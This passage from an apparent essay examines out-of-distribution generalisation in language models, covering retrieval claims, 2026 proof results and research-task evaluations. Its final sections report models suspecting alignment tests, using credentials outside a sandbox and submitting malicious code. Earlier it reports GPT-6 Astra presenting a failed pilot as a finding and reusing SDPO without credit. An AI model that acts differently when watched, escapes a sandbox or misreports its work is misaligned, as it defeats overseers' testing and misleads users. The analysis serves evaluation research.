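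Researchers could remove this ambiguity by specifying a reference learner. For example, they could put the supposed duplicate in a weaker model's prompt and check whether that model can then solve the test problem. If it still fails, a stronger model's success probably depends on more than the duplicate. Even if the duplicate is enough, researchers can only show that the stronger model used it by retraining that model without it or by estimating its effect with a method such as an influence function.

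### Drawing the boundary after the result

The argument from failure can become circular, as in one reply to eggsyntax's question about the fnurzle. The commenter proposed that out-of-distribution inputs are unusual ones, and gave the example of a contrived thought experiment that GPT-3.5 had answered absurdly. The commenter reasoned that this example could be classified as out of distribution because the model answers reasonably in most normal circumstances.

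If a prompt is called out of distribution because the model answered it badly, then "models give bad answers out of distribution" is true by definition. Suppose a model fails 36 of 100 tasks. The table compares a researcher who labelled 40 tasks as out of distribution before the test with one who gave that label to every failed task afterwards.

| When the researcher drew the boundary | Failures outside it | Failures inside it |
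|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| After the test | 36 of 36 | 0 of 64 |

The second row would show a perfect prediction even if coin tosses had decided which tasks the model failed, so it is not evidence that the boundary matters. The first row is evidence because it could have come out differently. If the model had failed 14 tasks outside the boundary and 22 inside, the failure rates would have been 35% and 37%, and the researcher would have had to conclude that the boundary made no difference.

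The commenter's idea can still be tested, because people can judge how unusual a prompt is without seeing the answer. The commenter also noticed that the model answered less extreme thought experiments well. A researcher could have people rank thought experiments from ordinary to bizarre, then test whether the model's answers get worse as the thought experiments get more bizarre.

A model may also fail because the prompt leaves out necessary information, or score badly because the scoring software misreads its answer, as happened when Olmo 3's mathematics score fell to zero. Showing that a task was out of distribution therefore requires evidence beyond the failure itself.

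### Approximate retrieval

The best-known theoretical basis for the argument from success is computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's view that language models perform approximate retrieval. A language model builds a likely continuation one token at a time, whereas a database returns the exact record requested or nothing. The model can therefore answer questions that match no stored text, but with no guarantee that the answer is right.

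*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check their own plans, since checking is also a form of reasoning. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, and a plausible-looking one will usually fail. The paper proposes using the model to suggest ideas and separate software to test each plan.

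The best evidence for the view came from changing the names in a problem. Kambhampati's group replaced the names of actions and objects in planning problems with unrelated words. This left the logic unchanged and would not affect ordinary planning software, but GPT-4 did far worse. A system that had worked out the plan from the stated rules should have been less affected. But people also find such problems harder, so the size of the drop in accuracy matters, and a drop by itself doesn't distinguish retrieval from reasoning. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

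Critics can object that the view is either false or too flexible to test. Spiesberger and colleagues describe it as the idea that some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity. For a task with numerical answers, we can write this as

f(x) = Σ s(x, xᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ s(x, xᵢ)

where s(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new question x and a training question xᵢ, and yᵢ is the answer to xᵢ. Suppose the training data give the squares of 2 and 4, which are 4 and 16. If 3 is equally similar to both, the formula gives 10 instead of 9. For 10 it can't give more than 16, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

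Taken literally, the formula can't describe a model that has learned to square numbers. A defender could use a more abstract measure that treats two problems as similar whenever the same method solves them, but then applying a known method to a new problem would count as retrieval, and so would most of what people call reasoning.

The view is testable if its supporters say in advance which changes should affect a model's performance. Such changes include renaming objects and replacing probable cipher messages with improbable ones, as McCoy and colleagues did. Both kinds of test supported the view for GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games without instructions counts against a strong version of the view, although practice on similar games may have helped.

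### Four mathematical results from 2026

AI models solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. These results are hard to reconcile with the argument from success, because nobody had published a solution to any of the problems.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for any ε > 0, n points in a plane have fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

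The Jacobian conjecture implies that if a function moves points around using polynomials and stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

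Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

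On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that transforms the vectors of a space, and an invariant subspace is a space within it that the operator maps into itself, such as the axis of a rotation. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone. An internal Anthropic model constructed an operator that has no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

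Whether these results are out of distribution depends on the definition.

| Condition for being out of distribution | Do the four results meet it? |
|---|---|
| The training data do not contain the exact text | Almost certainly, but so do most emails |
| The training data contain no solution, even in other words | Probably, because nobody knew of one |
| The training data contain nothing about the problem | No, because all four problems are famous |
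| The solution is far from every training document in an embedding | Unknown without the data, and dependent on the embedding |
| The training data lack the methods used in the solution | Unknown without the data |
| The model had not practised similar problems in reinforcement learning | Unknown without the data |

The second row includes "probably" because an equivalent result may have gone unnoticed in another field or in private data. People tend to argue about the fifth row. The training data almost certainly cover many relevant methods. For example, by the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces. A supporter of the argument from success could call their work "something like" the new counterexample.

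But mathematicians had been able to read Enflo and Read for decades. If we take mathematicians as the reference learners, that literature wasn't enough to solve the problem, so it contained no semantic duplicate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because no mathematician has read everything or has time to try every combination of methods. A model might succeed by trying more combinations, without extending any method further than people can. Its result would still be new and would fit the definition of compositional generalisation.

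Alpöge's guidance was part of the model's input for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, much as the Python examples were part of talkie's input. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and a model can do together. Researchers would need to compare the model's steps with Alpöge's suggestions to find out how far it generalised by itself.

OpenAI's training data are closed, so outsiders can't search them to settle a dispute about another result. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*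 and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (both 2026) report the disagreement.

### Research tasks without an exact check

Models have done much worse at research whose quality is a matter of judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

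The scores are rising quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a top score of 65% only three weeks earlier. In that round, models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work requiring judgement. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

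Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Part of their evidence is a test designed to rule out contamination, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

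The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers had written the original papers and knew that an AI had written the submissions, so they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the researchers repeated one of the tests.

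The agents failed because of how they handled suitable ideas and useful criticism, not because the questions were too far from the training data. They understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken, but rejected these ideas after trying them on small datasets that they had selected by hand or made up. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

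### Distance or ease of checking?

Two explanations could account for this pattern. If performance depends on distance from the training data, models should do well on familiar material and badly on unfamiliar material, whether or not anyone can check the answers. If performance depends on how easily answers can be checked, models should do well wherever software can recognise a correct answer, even on problems that nobody has solved.

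The mathematical results fit the second explanation better, because the problems were unsolved but a computer could check the proofs. Planning a machine-learning study is the opposite case. The web has thousands of examples, but no software can reliably tell a good plan from a mediocre one.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to calculate when the output can be checked, as with a proof or a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this as the reason for recent gains in coding and mathematics. It also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

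Checking also helps while a model works on a problem, because a checker can pick one correct attempt out of thousands. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Without a checker, someone has to choose an attempt, and a random choice succeeds 0.1% of the time. Live Science reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematical successes are also hard to compare with Epoch's scores, because the successes are the best results from an unknown number of problems and attempts, while Epoch's scores are averages over every task in a fixed set.

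An experiment by Epoch AI separates the explanations more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which came from a recent paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen that paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. After an adjustment for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

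If distance were the main obstacle, newer models should have had a large advantage, because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did get the highest score, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. But neither it nor Fable 5.1 matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. Knowing the idea helped GPT-6 Astra, but the models still had trouble carrying it out.

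The experiment also fits poorly with the simplest version of the checking explanation, because the task had a numerical score. However, each check required a training run that used a lot of compute, and the score depended partly on luck: GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better number. A proof checker is much faster, and luck can't change its result, so a more plausible version of the explanation is that models do best where checks are exact and take little compute.

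Even that version has exceptions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Of the wrong answers, 73% were to questions about images. Neither explanation predicts these errors, because the answers are easy to check and pictures of mugs are common.

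Overall, ease of checking fits the evidence better than distance from the pretraining data. But ease of checking may matter partly because it affects distance from later training data. When developers can check a kind of answer automatically, they can give a model a lot of practice at producing it, which brings similar problems closer to the model's reinforcement learning data. A claim about distance is therefore hard to compare with a claim about checking unless it specifies the training stage.

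Researchers could isolate the effect of checking by giving the same model the same problems with and without a checker. The problems would be equally far from the training data in both conditions, so any difference in the final answers would come from the checker. Testing the effect of checking during training would need a separate experiment, with an open model and two versions of its reinforcement learning.

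### When a model suspects a test

The same questions arise in safety testing, where developers use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in real use. If the model can tell tests from real use, the two are different distributions, and good behaviour in tests need not mean good behaviour in real use.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and warned that this makes its real-world behaviour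 harder to predict.

The 96% doesn't show that the model can recognise tests, because it might be just as suspicious of ordinary users. Total variation distance makes this precise, since it is at least as large as the difference for any single event. If the model suspects a test in 96% of tests and in a share q of real conversations, then

d(tests, real use) ≥ |0.96 − q|

If q is 10%, the distance is at least 0.86. If q is also 96%, the model's suspicions are not evidence of a difference. A developer has to examine real conversations to measure q.

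A difference between the distributions matters only if suspicion changes what the model does. Let a be the rate of bad behaviour when the model suspects a test and b the rate when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share s of cases, then

overall rate = s · a + (1 − s) · b

The calculation is the same as the one for short and long reviews. With invented rates of a = 1% and b = 10%, bad behaviour would appear in about 1.4% of cases in tests with s = 96%, and in 9.1% of cases in real use with s = 10%.

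More tests of the same kind give little information about b. If 1,000 tests show no bad behaviour, the overall rate in such tests is very probably below 0.3%. But if the model was unsuspicious in only 40 of them, those 40 are compatible with b as high as 7.2%, at the 95% confidence level. The 40 tests may also be unusual in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Better behaviour in tests is hard to distinguish from better recognition of tests. In one recent set of tests, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 may be safer, more likely to treat a scenario as a test, or both.

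In July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute then tested whether the model did this because it thought the target was fictional. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, which did not lower the rate of attacks. If the model believed what it was told, then thinking the target was fictional doesn't explain its behaviour, but it may not have believed it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

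### What a testable claim must state

For others to be able to test a claim that a model does or does not generalise out of distribution, it has to specify:

- the reference data, such as a named public corpus
- the training stage or stages that the comparison covers
- the similarity relation that determines which tasks count as close to those data
- a prediction, made before the test, including which results would show it to be wrong.

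The similarity relation can decide the conclusion, as it did in the two studies of how CLIP handles sketches.

A claim that meets all four requirements might concern Olmo 3 Instruct and the data from every stage of its training. Researchers would write new programming problems and search the data for semantic duplicates until they had 100 problems with a duplicate and 100 without. Judges who don't know how the model performed would identify the duplicates using a fixed written definition. The prediction might be that the model's accuracy is at least 20 percentage points lower on the problems without duplicates.

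The two groups would have to be equally difficult for people, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier competition problems were more likely to have duplicates. With 100 problems in each group and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about seven points. The experiment could detect a gap of 20 points, but a gap of five would reach twice the standard error only with about 800 problems in each group.

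Outsiders don't know exactly what data a closed model was trained on, but they can still test narrower claims about generalisation. They can predict how much accuracy will fall when they rename the objects in a planning problem, or measure how much a checker helps. They can also use a public corpus in place of the training data, although the model may have been trained on problems that the corpus doesn't contain. Only the developer, or an evaluator with access to the training data, could test the claim that a solution used no method from that data.
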